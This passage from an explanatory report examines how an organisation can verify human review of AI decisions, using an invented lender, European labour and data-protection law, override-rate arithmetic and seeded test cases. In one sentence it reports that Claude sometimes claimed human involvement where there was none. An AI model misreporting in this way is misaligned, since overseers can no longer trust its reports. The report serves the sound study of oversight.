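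The court's reasons suggest how an employer might design a lawful measure. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the judges accepted the 1.25-second indicator because it flagged abnormally fast actions that might be mistakes and did not impose a working speed. It applied to only one of four tasks. The idle-time indicator appeared only after more than ten consecutive minutes of inactivity and did not govern legally required breaks. The judges also read the indicator for shorter interruptions more narrowly than the CNIL had, as covering the moments just before and after scheduled breaks.

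Amazon lost on retention because it could not explain why it needed each indicator for the full 31 days to reassign staff, give advice, plan work or assess performance. For the invented lender, 31 days of review times would be roughly 240 entries per reviewer. The ruling does not always forbid keeping them, but the lender would need a reason to keep each entry that long, and possible future use would not be enough.

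The lender can mostly avoid conflict with the AI Act's six-month minimum for system logs by storing reviewers' timings separately from the log of the AI system's recommendations. It can then keep the log for six months and delete the timings after a week, once it has calculated an average.

### What a works council can and cannot agree to

In Germany, the lender might need the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents employees, before switching the software on. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets "designed to" as covering any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Loan software that logs which account closed which file would normally qualify.

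If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. It has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, so the works council has a strong position but not a permanent veto. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the works council can ask a court to stop it. The right has limits. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the company could not see what those accounts recorded. Nobody can exercise the right where employees have not elected a works council.

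A signed agreement does not make unlawful monitoring lawful. The EU Court of Justice dealt with this in *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23, 2024). A German company was moving its staff records to Workday, a cloud-based personnel system, and had agreed with its works council on a short list of data it could transfer during the trial, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers. The chairman of the works council complained that the company had also sent salary details, private contact information, tax numbers and marital status to a server in the United States. He argued that invented data would have been enough for a trial.

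The Federal Labour Court asked whether such an agreement had to satisfy the whole of the GDPR, and whether judges should defer to the people who negotiated it. The EU Court decided in December 2024 that agreements must comply with the GDPR's general rules, including necessity, and that courts may review this fully. There is a reasonable argument for deference, because employers and works councils know the business far better than a judge and will usually have balanced the interests already. The parties can still agree which performance checks take place, as Mondaq's *CJEU ruling on works agreements* explains, but their agreement only adds detail to the GDPR's legal bases and does not create new ones.

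Lawyers had hoped that the German court would then apply these principles to the agreement and clarify the limits. According to Bird & Bird's *Germany*, the court awarded the chairman €200 in compensation but did not review the agreement, because he had narrowed his claim at the hearing. So it remains uncertain how closely German judges will examine an agreement that allows an employer to record, for example, individual override rates. A lender would be wise to write down why each item in its agreement is necessary, as it would without a works council.

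### When the monitoring tool is itself AI

A program that counts how many recommendations each reviewer changed is not necessarily artificial intelligence. But if the lender bought a system that learns from past logs to predict which reviewers are becoming careless, that system would be high-risk, like the credit model, because Annex III of the AI Act lists AI systems intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of people at work. The lender would have to assign a competent person to oversee it, and an inspector could ask for evidence that this person's oversight was real as well. By far the easiest way to avoid this extra layer of oversight is not to use a second AI system.

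Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. Like the other duties for Annex III systems, this one starts on 2 December 2027. It does not give workers a say in whether the employer uses the system.

The lender could avoid even these duties by using simpler software. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Act does not cover management tools outside its definition of AI. A spreadsheet that ranks the 25 reviewers by speed may do as much harm as a machine-learning model and be subject only to the GDPR and national labour law.

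Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data such as facial expressions or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. A webcam tool that reports when a reviewer seems bored or frustrated would be illegal in the EU, even if it helped the lender spot flagging attention. The Act's preamble does not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, so a tool that detected only tiredness might fall outside the ban. The lender would still have to justify a permanent camera under the GDPR, which would be very hard for an office job.

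### Rules on the way in Europe

The Platform Work Directive goes further than the AI Act, but it covers only people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) describes their rights to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also forbids platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and two days before that deadline Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to do so (*EU*, 2026).

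The lender's 25 reviewers are ordinary employees, so the directive does not protect them. It might apply if the lender instead sent its 6,000 files a month to freelancers through an online platform.

The European Commission wants to address ordinary employment in a Quality Jobs Act. Angene (2026) reports in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that a consultation on it ran until 28 September 2026 and that its aims included protecting employees from excessive monitoring. It was still undecided whether there would be one directive or several. At the end of November the Commission had not published a proposal, and Aloisi and De Stefano reported that the responsible vice-president, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped it would be adopted in early December. Parliament and the member states would then still have to agree on a text, so the lender could not plan around it for some time.

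Employers and unions disagree about whether new rules are needed. Pape reports that BusinessEurope, which represents employers, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. BusinessEurope is objecting to the package as a whole, not defending any particular kind of monitoring. The European Trade Union Confederation wants legislation on algorithmic management based on the principle that a human is in control. In December 2025, the European Parliament called for a directive on algorithmic management, with provisions on data protection, human oversight and consultation of workers.

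One good argument for the unions' position has little to do with privacy. Aloisi and De Stefano observe that a system can comply with data protection law while imposing unreasonable targets, such as the lender's quota of 240 files per reviewer. Because the quota is the same for everyone and contains no information about individuals, a reviewer who finds it impossible to meet gets little help from the GDPR. Yet the quota may affect whether the 300 wrong recommendations get proper attention more than anything else does. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess such risks before they introduce a system, and they want collective bargaining over its design, because workers have no real influence if they only hear about a system shortly before it is installed.

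The employers' worry about administrative burden also has some basis. In an October survey of small and medium-sized EU companies, cited by Aloisi and De Stefano, 42% already used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses. Many of these firms have no privacy lawyer. If a new law required a separate assessment on top of those under the GDPR and the AI Act, some would probably fill in a template without changing their practices.

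### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's main principles when it left the EU, and in its 2023 guidance on monitoring workers the ICO tells employers to choose the least intrusive means of achieving their purpose. British employees have no equivalent of the German right of co-determination. In 2024 the Labour Party promised to require employers to consult and negotiate with unions or elected staff representatives before introducing surveillance technology. The government consulted on the issue in 2026, but the consultation does not itself oblige a lender to negotiate.

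American employers have much more freedom. Federal law generally allows them to monitor activity on their own systems for business reasons or with consent, and it doesn't require the monitoring to be proportionate. New York requires written notice of electronic monitoring, but notice is only the first item on the Strasbourg list. California comes closest to the European approach, since its privacy law covers employees and requires businesses to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate.

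California has also added two laws about work. Governor Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, it bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on one primarily, a human must corroborate its output first. AB 1883 bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotional states or collect their neural data. *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, objects that SB 947 lets the scoring and logging continue, and that the person who corroborates a score may have nothing to check it against except the system's own numbers. That person would then be rubber-stamping a decision about the reviewer's job, just as a reviewer can rubber-stamp a decision about an applicant's loan.

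According to FAIR Act NJ (2026), unions in New Jersey are campaigning for a bill that would stop employers from using AI on workers' devices to monitor them outside working hours. The bill would not affect what an employer records during a shift.

### Six kinds of data at the lender

Suppose the invented lender operates in the EU and its software vendor offers to record six things about each review. The table gives the probable legal position for each. National law and the details of the scheme could change some of the answers, especially the one on review duration.

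| Data | Oversight question | Less intrusive way to answer it | Likely legal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reason | What did the reviewer decide, and why? | None for a disputed file; totals are enough for routine reports | Lawful with restricted access |
| Timestamps | Did the review come before the decision took effect? | One time per file instead of a trail of clicks | Lawful if limited to that |
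| Review duration | Do reviewers have enough time? | Working hours divided by files, or a short sample averaged over the team | Team average lawful; permanent individual record doubtful |
| Screen recording | Did the reviewer consult the documents? | A note that the payslip was opened, or a brief study with volunteers | Unlawful as a routine |
| Keystrokes | Was the reviewer active? | The saved decision and reason | Unlawful |
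| Gaze | Did the reviewer look at the evidence? | A test with known errors | Unlawful as a routine, and banned outright if AI infers emotions |

The lender can most easily justify recording the decision and the reason, because it may need both to defend a refusal in court. It may also have to show who the reviewer was, but a code can replace the name for most purposes, with a small number of people authorised to look up the name after a complaint. To avoid the Polish program's bias against disagreement, the lender should ask for a short reason for every decision.

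Timestamps can reveal more than the lender intended. If the software records when a reviewer opens and closes a file, anyone can calculate the time spent on it. Closing times alone are nearly as informative when someone works through a queue, because the gap between one approval and the next is roughly the time spent on the later file. Amazon's 1.25-second indicator worked this way. The lender needs only the order of events to prove that review came first. It could keep the exact times under restricted access for disputes and show managers nothing more precise than the date.

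Lawyers are most likely to disagree about recording review duration. If workload figures are not enough and the lender wants to measure actual review times, a two-week sample averaged over the 25 reviewers would be far easier to defend than a permanent record for each of them. The Conseil d'État's ruling gives the lender an argument for a middle option, in which the software flags any approval made too quickly for anyone to have read the file and sends that file to a colleague for a second look. The flag would identify possible errors, as Amazon's did, without setting a target speed. The lender could delete the flag once the colleague had checked the file. If it instead added up each reviewer's flags for the annual appraisal, it would need to justify that separate purpose too.

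Screen recording would show whether the reviewer opened the payslip. It would also capture passwords, private messages and every applicant's financial details, so the lender would create a second copy of its most sensitive customer data to supervise its staff. In December 2024 the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 over software that took regular screenshots of employees' computers and counted periods without keyboard or mouse activity as inactivity. But a brief recording of volunteers working on invented files, made to find out whether the screen layout hides the payslip, could well be lawful.

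Keystroke logs seem useless for verifying oversight. A reviewer may read a file carefully for several minutes without typing, or type constantly because they are writing to a friend. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court considered the case of a web developer whose employer had used a program to log all keyboard input and take regular screenshots, then dismissed the developer for doing private work in office hours. The court refused to admit the data as evidence because the employer had installed the program without a concrete suspicion of a crime or another serious breach of duty. A general wish to know whether reviewers are paying attention falls well short of that standard.

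Gaze tracking could show whether a reviewer looked at the wrong figure, so it sounds like the most direct evidence of the six. Its status under the AI Act depends on what the software infers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices place a tool that tracks where students look during an online exam outside the ban on emotion recognition, but a tool that infers their interest and attention within it. The lender would want to know about attention. Even a tracker outside the ban would need a camera or sensor pointed at each reviewer's face all day, and the lender would have to explain why a few test files containing known errors would not serve its purpose. The test files would probably work better, because a tired reviewer can look straight at a wrong figure without noticing the error.

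## What approval rates, override rates and review times can show

Before recording anything about individual reviewers, the lender can work out whether the job it has given them is possible, using only a staff list and simple arithmetic.

### Evidence that needs no telemetry

Suppose each of the 25 reviewers has 20 hours a month for checking credit recommendations. Together they have 500 hours for 6,000 files, or 5 minutes a file. If a competent review takes 12 minutes, reviewing every file would take 1,200 hours. The lender would need 60 reviewers on the same hours, or 48 hours a month from each of the 25. With their current hours, the reviewers can't competently review every file, even if they sign off on all of them.

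Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this constraint as

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is the number of outputs to review, *L* the time each one needs at the required depth, and *C* the reviewer time available. When the left side is larger, *C* divided by *V* × *L* gives the share of the work that fits. At the lender this is 500/1,200, or about 42%. The reviewers could give 2,500 files the full 12 minutes and leave 3,500 unread. If they gave every routine file a one-minute glance, they would have time to review only about 2,180 others in full.

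Naito describes the formula as an uncalibrated hypothesis about how institutions behave, but cites evidence from patent offices that supports it. After promotions that cut the hours allotted to each application, patent examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

The 12-minute figure is the weak point in the lender's calculation. The lender could measure the time needed by having experienced reviewers work through a sample of closed files with no queue waiting. The time will vary by type of file. In an example from the EDPS, checking that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Similarly, the file of an applicant with one employer and one payslip may take 4 minutes and that of a self-employed applicant 25, so the lender should do the calculation separately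 for each type.

Hiring more reviewers may only help for a while. Naito calculates that if the review load grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority work or add reviewers. Slowing the system down makes applicants wait longer for an answer, but the lender can at least see the delay.

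An inspector can also find evidence in the lender's documents. The EDPS checklist covers whether the task description explicitly lets operators override the system, whether the organisation keeps an up-to-date list of the skills each role needs, and whether training includes exercises based on known failures. If the lender's job description says nothing about changing a recommendation, the inspector has found a problem without opening the logs. If the documents are in order, the inspector still has to ask what the reviewers do, as the Polish program showed.

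### Innocent and damaging explanations

Most review software already produces figures that seem to answer this. Each has at least one reassuring explanation and one worrying one.

| Figure | What the software counts | Innocent explanation | Damaging explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High approval rate | Files where the decision matches the recommendation | The AI system is usually right | Reviewers accept recommendations without checking |
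| High override rate | Files where the reviewer changed or rejected the recommendation | Reviewers catch many errors | Reviewers spoil sound recommendations |
| Low escalation rate | Files passed to a senior colleague | Reviewers can settle most cases themselves | They fear looking slow or incompetent |
| High escalation rate | The same | The month brought unusual cases | Reviewers avoid taking responsibility |
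| Short review time | Minutes between opening and closing a file | The file was simple | Nobody read it |
| Long review time | The same | The reviewer examined it closely | It sat open while the reviewer did something else |

Ahn (2026) warns in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* that a high correction rate does not necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading actual cases alongside the numbers. Managers tend to worry about high approval rates and welcome high override rates, but a reviewer who distrusts applicants from a certain district could produce a high override rate by rejecting people the AI system had rightly recommended for a loan.

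The escalation rate is particularly hard to interpret because it depends on how senior colleagues respond. If they take a week to answer, reviewers will stop asking, and the rate will fall even if the files are no easier. The lender could check for this by measuring how long escalated files wait, which tracks the procedure and can be recorded without reviewers' names.

### An upper limit on the catch rate

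The override rate becomes much more useful when the lender compares it with the AI system's error rate. Suppose the reviewers changed 180 of the 6,000 recommendations last month, an override rate of 3%. To correct a wrong recommendation a reviewer has to change it, so every correction is also an override. The number of corrections, *c*, therefore cannot be larger than 180. Since 300 recommendations were wrong,

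catch rate = *c*/300 ≤ 180/300 = 60%

Dividing the overrides and the errors by the total number of recommendations gives the general rule:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ AI error rate

The lender's reviewers overrode 3% of recommendations and 5% were wrong, so the reviewers caught at most 60% of the wrong ones (3% ÷ 5%). They missed at least 120 of the 300 wrong recommendations, and may have missed all 300, because the 180 overrides could all have been changes to sound recommendations.

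The rule also limits how much good the review can have done. With *w* again standing for the sound recommendations that reviewers spoiled, *c* + *w* = 180, and the number of wrong decisions left after review, 300 − *c* + *w*, becomes

480 − 2*c*

This ranges from 120, if every override was right, to 480, if none was. The review reduced errors only if more than half of the overrides were right (*c* > 90).

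Such figures can therefore disprove effective oversight but seldom prove it. If the lender had told a regulator that its reviewers catch 80% of errors, two monthly totals could refute the claim, neither of which identifies a reviewer. But if reviewers had overridden 300 recommendations, the same number that were wrong, the upper limit on the share of errors caught would be 100%, which rules nothing out. If they had overridden 400, they must have wrongly overridden at least 100 sound recommendations.

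The limit holds only if the software counts every way of correcting an error. A reviewer who notices that the AI system misread a salary might enter the right figure, run the system again and approve the new recommendation. The log then records only an approval, even though the reviewer caught an error. The Polish counsellors who entered a substitute for homelessness also influenced the result without overriding it. Escalated files can cause the same problem. If senior colleagues changed another 30 recommendations that the log did not count, the limit would be 210/300, or 70%.

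The lender also has to estimate the error rate from a sample of files, and the limit depends on that estimate. The limit would be 75% if the true rate were 4% and 50% if it were 6%, so a lender that reports the limit should give a range.

The same reasoning applies to a single reviewer, but only over enough files. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. If wrong recommendations arrive at random at a rate of 5%, a batch of 20 files has a 36% chance of containing none, so a reviewer who changed nothing may have checked everything. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes such a case, in which an AI reviewer checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing, and no naturally occurring errors were found for a planned comparison. Over a month of 240 files, the chance of no errors falls to about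 five in a million, and a reviewer with no overrides has almost certainly missed some.

Smaller differences between reviewers mean much less, because chance alone could easily give one reviewer 6 wrong recommendations in a month and another 18. If the lender ranked its 25 reviewers by override rate, the ranking would partly reflect which files they happened to receive.

### The 95% figure from Spain

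Spain's VioGén system shows how much people can read into an approval rate. Since 2007, police have used it to assess the risk of repeat violence against women who report a violent partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software adds up the weighted answers, and the resulting risk level determines how much police protection the woman gets.

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, an organisation that investigates algorithms, reports that officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. Eticas worked with a foundation that supports survivors of domestic violence, but the Interior Ministry did not give Eticas the system's data. The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials were still giving a figure of about 95% a decade later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*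 (2024).

Eticas' summary, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, concludes that the decision is being left to an algorithm. That may be true, but the 95% does not establish it, because under the rules Eticas described, officers could raise a score but not lower it. An officer who was sure that a score was too high had to keep it, and the case counted towards the 95%, so part of the approval rate reflects the rules rather than the officers' judgement.

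The audit also refers at one point to 95% of officers instead of 95% of cases. These shares can be very different. In Poland, almost half of the counsellors had changed a classification at least once, but together they changed fewer than 1% of all classifications.

To calculate an upper limit on the officers' catch rate, Spain would need to know how many scores were too low. Further harm does not prove that an officer should have raised a woman's score, because a woman whose risk really is low can still be attacked. The Star cites Interior Ministry figures under which about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% at low risk reported further harm, but Spain can't get that number from these figures alone.

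The New York Times found that 55 of 98 murdered women in a judicial review (56%) had negligible or low scores, compared with about 87% of all active cases in Eticas' figures for 2021. The comparison is rough because the periods differ. Still, the scores seem to have carried some information about danger, though they were too low for many of the women who most needed protection. Neither percentage measures how often an officer had good reason to raise a score and did not.

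Eticas cites researchers who observed that officers relied more on the automatic score when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. This may be better evidence of rubber-stamping than the 95%. If the cases had not changed, a rise in approvals under pressure would suggest that officers were checking less. Eticas had no data on how this affected the women. In the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, an expert says there are still no good answers about how officers use the tool.

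*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (The Star, 2025) reports that Spain has since overhauled the system. A new protocol and a new platform, VioGén-2, took effect on 30 June 2025 under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), so the 95% approval rate applies to the old system. By January 2025 police had carried out more than 7.1 million assessments. If officers changed 5% of them, they changed over 350,000 scores, and the approval rate doesn't show how many of those changes were right.

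### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Approval rates can also mislead when people change how they oversee a system. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this among users of Claude Code, the company's AI agent for programming. An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or sending messages. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can turn on automatic approval. They can also interrupt it while it works.

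Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But interruptions rose too. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

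Oversight seems to weaken with experience if measured only by approvals, but to strengthen if measured only by interruptions. Anthropic believes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the work, intervening when necessary. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Users who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session.

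Interruptions are also a poor measure of caught errors. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users had what they needed and wanted to continue on their own.

Anthropic also studied 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Claude estimated that 73% of these actions had a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds because its checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The estimate was lower for complex work (67%) than for the simplest tasks (87%).

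To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's staff did not read the conversations, and the analysis left out groups of similar actions with too few actions or customers. This let the company study oversight at very large scale without building files on individuals. But the results could miss an unusual and dangerous use by a handful of customers. The company also could not see whether someone reviewed an agent's work later, outside its systems. The study does not measure how many of the agent's mistakes users let through, so nobody can use the 9% to calculate a limit on the share of mistakes users catch.

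Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a human to approve every action, because this could slow people down without making anything safer. The company sells the agent and benefits from fewer interruptions, and its figures do not show that watching catches more errors than approving. Ghanem similarly predicts that, for security software handling high volumes, a sampled audit catches more errors than individual approval, but presents this as a hypothesis for others to test. The lender has less freedom to experiment, because Article 22 of the GDPR would probably apply to its refusals if it stopped reviewing them individually before they took effect.

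### Why review time misleads

When a reviewer approves a long file after eight seconds, the review time can show that the reviewer did not read it. Except in such extreme cases, review time is probably the least reliable of the routine measures, although it seems the most direct.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents over about seven months. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Yet the median time to a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

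The recorded times mostly measured waiting, because the clock started when the agent submitted the code and stopped when the reviewer responded. The threefold increase therefore doesn't show that reviewers had become more careful. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers had longer backlogs or were leaving routine submissions until later. The lender's software would have the same problem if it measured from when a recommendation arrived. Measuring from when the reviewer opens the file helps, but still counts time spent on a telephone call as review.

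Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rising approvals. Reviewers may have learned that the code deserved more trust, given in to a growing workload, or fallen into the habit of approving. The researchers favour habit, mainly because reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to comment less. But better code would also give reviewers less to comment on, and the study had no direct measure of code quality.

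Two other results make it less convincing that approvals rose because the agents' code improved. Approvals rose as each reviewer gained experience but hardly at all with the calendar date, whereas better agents should have raised approvals for all reviewers over time. In the same repositories, approval of code written by humans fell over the period, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Neither result shows whether reviewers were acting out of habit or justified trust, because reviewers also learn from experience when trust is justified.

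Short review times can also reflect a sensible use of limited time. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who glances at each draft, judges how likely it is to contain an error, and closely checks only the risky ones. In the model, the level of risk that prompts a close check rises when keeping other work waiting does more harm, and falls when a missed error would do more harm. A two-minute review could therefore come from an expert who recognised an easy file, or from someone who would have checked more closely if the queue had been shorter.

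The average review time is even less informative for the lender, because staffing largely determines it. If 25 reviewers spend a combined 500 hours on 6,000 files, the average is 5 minutes per file, however carefully they read. Timing each reviewer for a month would mostly reproduce an average that the lender could already calculate from total hours and files.

A longer time is sometimes the warning sign. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring how long people take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. If this time lengthens when many alerts arrive at once, the reviewers may be overwhelmed. The delay matters because a problem can do damage until someone fixes it. The lender could similarly measure how long it takes to stop a fault that misreads payslips after the first report. This would show how quickly it responds to faults without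 timing anyone's reading.

### Choosing between the proposed indicators

Most recent proposals include some version of the override rate and review time. They differ mainly in what they compare these figures with.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking approvals per hour, review time per item, the age of the queue, escalation and override rates, and whether reviewers catch planted errors. The tracking is meant to show when reviewers have too much to do, so the lender could use team totals without names. Ghanem compares the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and the median review time with the time available, which makes both figures easier to interpret. Ahn adds the reasons for rejecting an output and the reviewers' training.

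*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) is closest to the lender's business. It proposes checking how long approvals take, how often people edit or reject what the agent proposes, whether the screen shows them the consequences, and how good their reviews are, judged from a sample. If approvals are a formality, the organisation should treat the agent as more autonomous than its policy claims. For a lender that had told customers that a person makes every decision, this result would cast doubt on that statement.

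Yu and colleagues recommend closer attention to individuals, including second checks when someone approves a long run of submissions. The lender would have to set the threshold carefully. If 5% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who caught every error and never overrode a correct recommendation would still have about a one in five chance of approving the next 30 files in a row. A second check triggered at 30 would regularly flag excellent reviewers, and might teach them to reject a file occasionally to avoid it.

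*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, because override figures don show whether those approvals were right. The lender's reviewers approved 5,820 recommendations, of which between 120 and 300 were wrong. A second person re-examining 300 randomly chosen approvals could expect to find about 6 wrong ones if every override had corrected an error, and about 15 if none had.

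## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

An override log can give the lender an upper limit on its reviewers' catch rate, but it does not show which recommendations were wrong. To find the catch rate itself, someone has to establish the right answer for a set of cases and compare it with what the reviewers did. The lender can plant cases whose answers it already knows, ask a second person to work out the answers to real cases, or run a study in which recruited participants review prepared files.

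### Catches and false overrides

A reviewer could pass a test that counts only caught errors by rejecting every recommendation, including the correct ones. The lender therefore also has to count false overrides, which are changes to correct recommendations.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two counts. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, separating sensitivity (how well a person can tell wrong outputs from sound ones) from response bias (how readily the person reports an error given the same evidence). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to AI models that check recommendations, and describes response bias as where the overseer draws the line between flawed and sound work.

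The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false override rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. It is zero for 50%, positive above that and negative below.

Suppose that 150 of last month's 180 overrides corrected an error and 30 replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one. The catch rate is 150/300, or 50%, and the false override rate is 30/5,700, or about 0.5%. This gives a *d′* of 2.56. Reviewers missed 150 errors and introduced 30, so 180 decisions are wrong after review.

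Suppose a manager tells the reviewers to be more suspicious. They become no better at telling good recommendations from bad, so *d′* stays at 2.56, but they start rejecting on weaker evidence and their catch rate rises to 80%. Under the standard model, their false override rate rises to 4.3%, which means they reject 245 sound recommendations. A chart of the catch rate would show a great improvement, but with the 60 errors the reviewers still miss, the lender makes 305 wrong decisions, slightly more than the 300 it would have made with no review.

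How suspicious reviewers should be of an AI system depends on how accurate they are compared with it. In the model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a tendency to accept advice improves results when the AI system is more accurate than the person, and can worsen results when the person is more accurate. Overall accuracy does not show whether reviewers have this tendency. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement can miss a change in how much evidence people require before they decide.

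Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend the analysis to unfair outputs, where the scores also depend on the chosen standard of fairness. Two equally observant reviewers could score very differently on an applicant whom the AI system marked down for spending two years caring for a parent.

### Seeded cases in live work

A seeded case contains a known error, and the lender places it among real cases. Someone outside the review team invents an applicant whose payslip shows a monthly salary of €2,400, and attaches a recommendation to lend based on a salary of €4,200. The software adds the file to the ordinary queue at a random time. The reviewer decides it like any other. The software records whether they corrected the recommendation, then withdraws the file before the lender acts on the decision. The catch rate is the share of seeded cases that reviewers corrected.

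The lender should also plant a few error-free files prepared in the same way, or reviewers may learn that anything slightly unfamiliar is wrong. The lender will learn little about false overrides from these files, because at a rate of 0.5%, even 200 files would produce only about one false override.

If a competent review takes 12 minutes, 200 seeded cases a quarter take 40 of the reviewers' 1,500 hours. Preparing believable files may well take longer than reviewing them. The lender also has to take eight real files off each reviewer's quarterly quota to make room for the eight seeded ones. Otherwise reviewers will have less time for real applicants' files.

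Invented applicants make the test much safer, because nobody gets a loan they cannot repay if a reviewer misses the error. A false recommendation in a real person's file could lead to a real refusal if the lender failed to withdraw it. The EDPS recommends injecting anomalies only where they cause no harm. The lender also has to keep invented applicants away from credit agencies and out of the data it uses to retrain the AI system.

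The test has to deceive reviewers about which files are seeded, because it would not work if they could recognise them. The lender can still tell reviewers that it seeds cases.

The result should carry over to real work better than results from most tests, since reviewers have their usual queue and interruptions. The seeded errors are the weak point, because a lender that builds them from past mistakes can only use mistakes that somebody noticed, and those are probably easier to catch than the rest.

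### What airports have learned

Airports have far more experience with seeded cases than lenders do. In Threat Image Projection (TIP), software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the software inserted the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without it. This is one way to keep a planted error from affecting a real person.

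Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million projections that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The target was to project a threat image onto 2.9% of bags. To find out how many projections it takes to tell a good screener from a weak one, the researchers repeatedly split each screener's results in two and checked whether the halves agreed.

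In the first six months, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. In the last six months, the same reliability took 189 projections, because nearly everyone was scoring close to the maximum and screeners differed less. Buser and colleagues consider 0.7 enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average.

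The European Union requires additional training for airport screeners whose detection rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners based on their results. An average screener sees 345 projected threat images in six months, but in the last six months, 82% of screeners had seen too few for their detection rates to reach a reliability of 0.8.

The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the items in 1,184 tests. Those who did better on projected items also did better on real ones. Screeners whose projection score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. Projection scores therefore help predict how well screeners catch real items. However, screeners caught a larger share of projected items than of real ones, so a score of 90%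 does not mean that a screener will find 90% of real weapons.

Unrealistic images are one likely reason. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners judged that 24% of projected images in a representative sample contained visible flaws. To measure how much such flaws helped screeners, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed 83 professional screeners 600 projected images mixed with images that contained no threat. Screeners found an item more easily when it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, as it did in about one projected image in six. The researchers estimate that without those images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. That distortion is small, but a lender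 could easily produce a larger one if all its invented payslips came from the same template.

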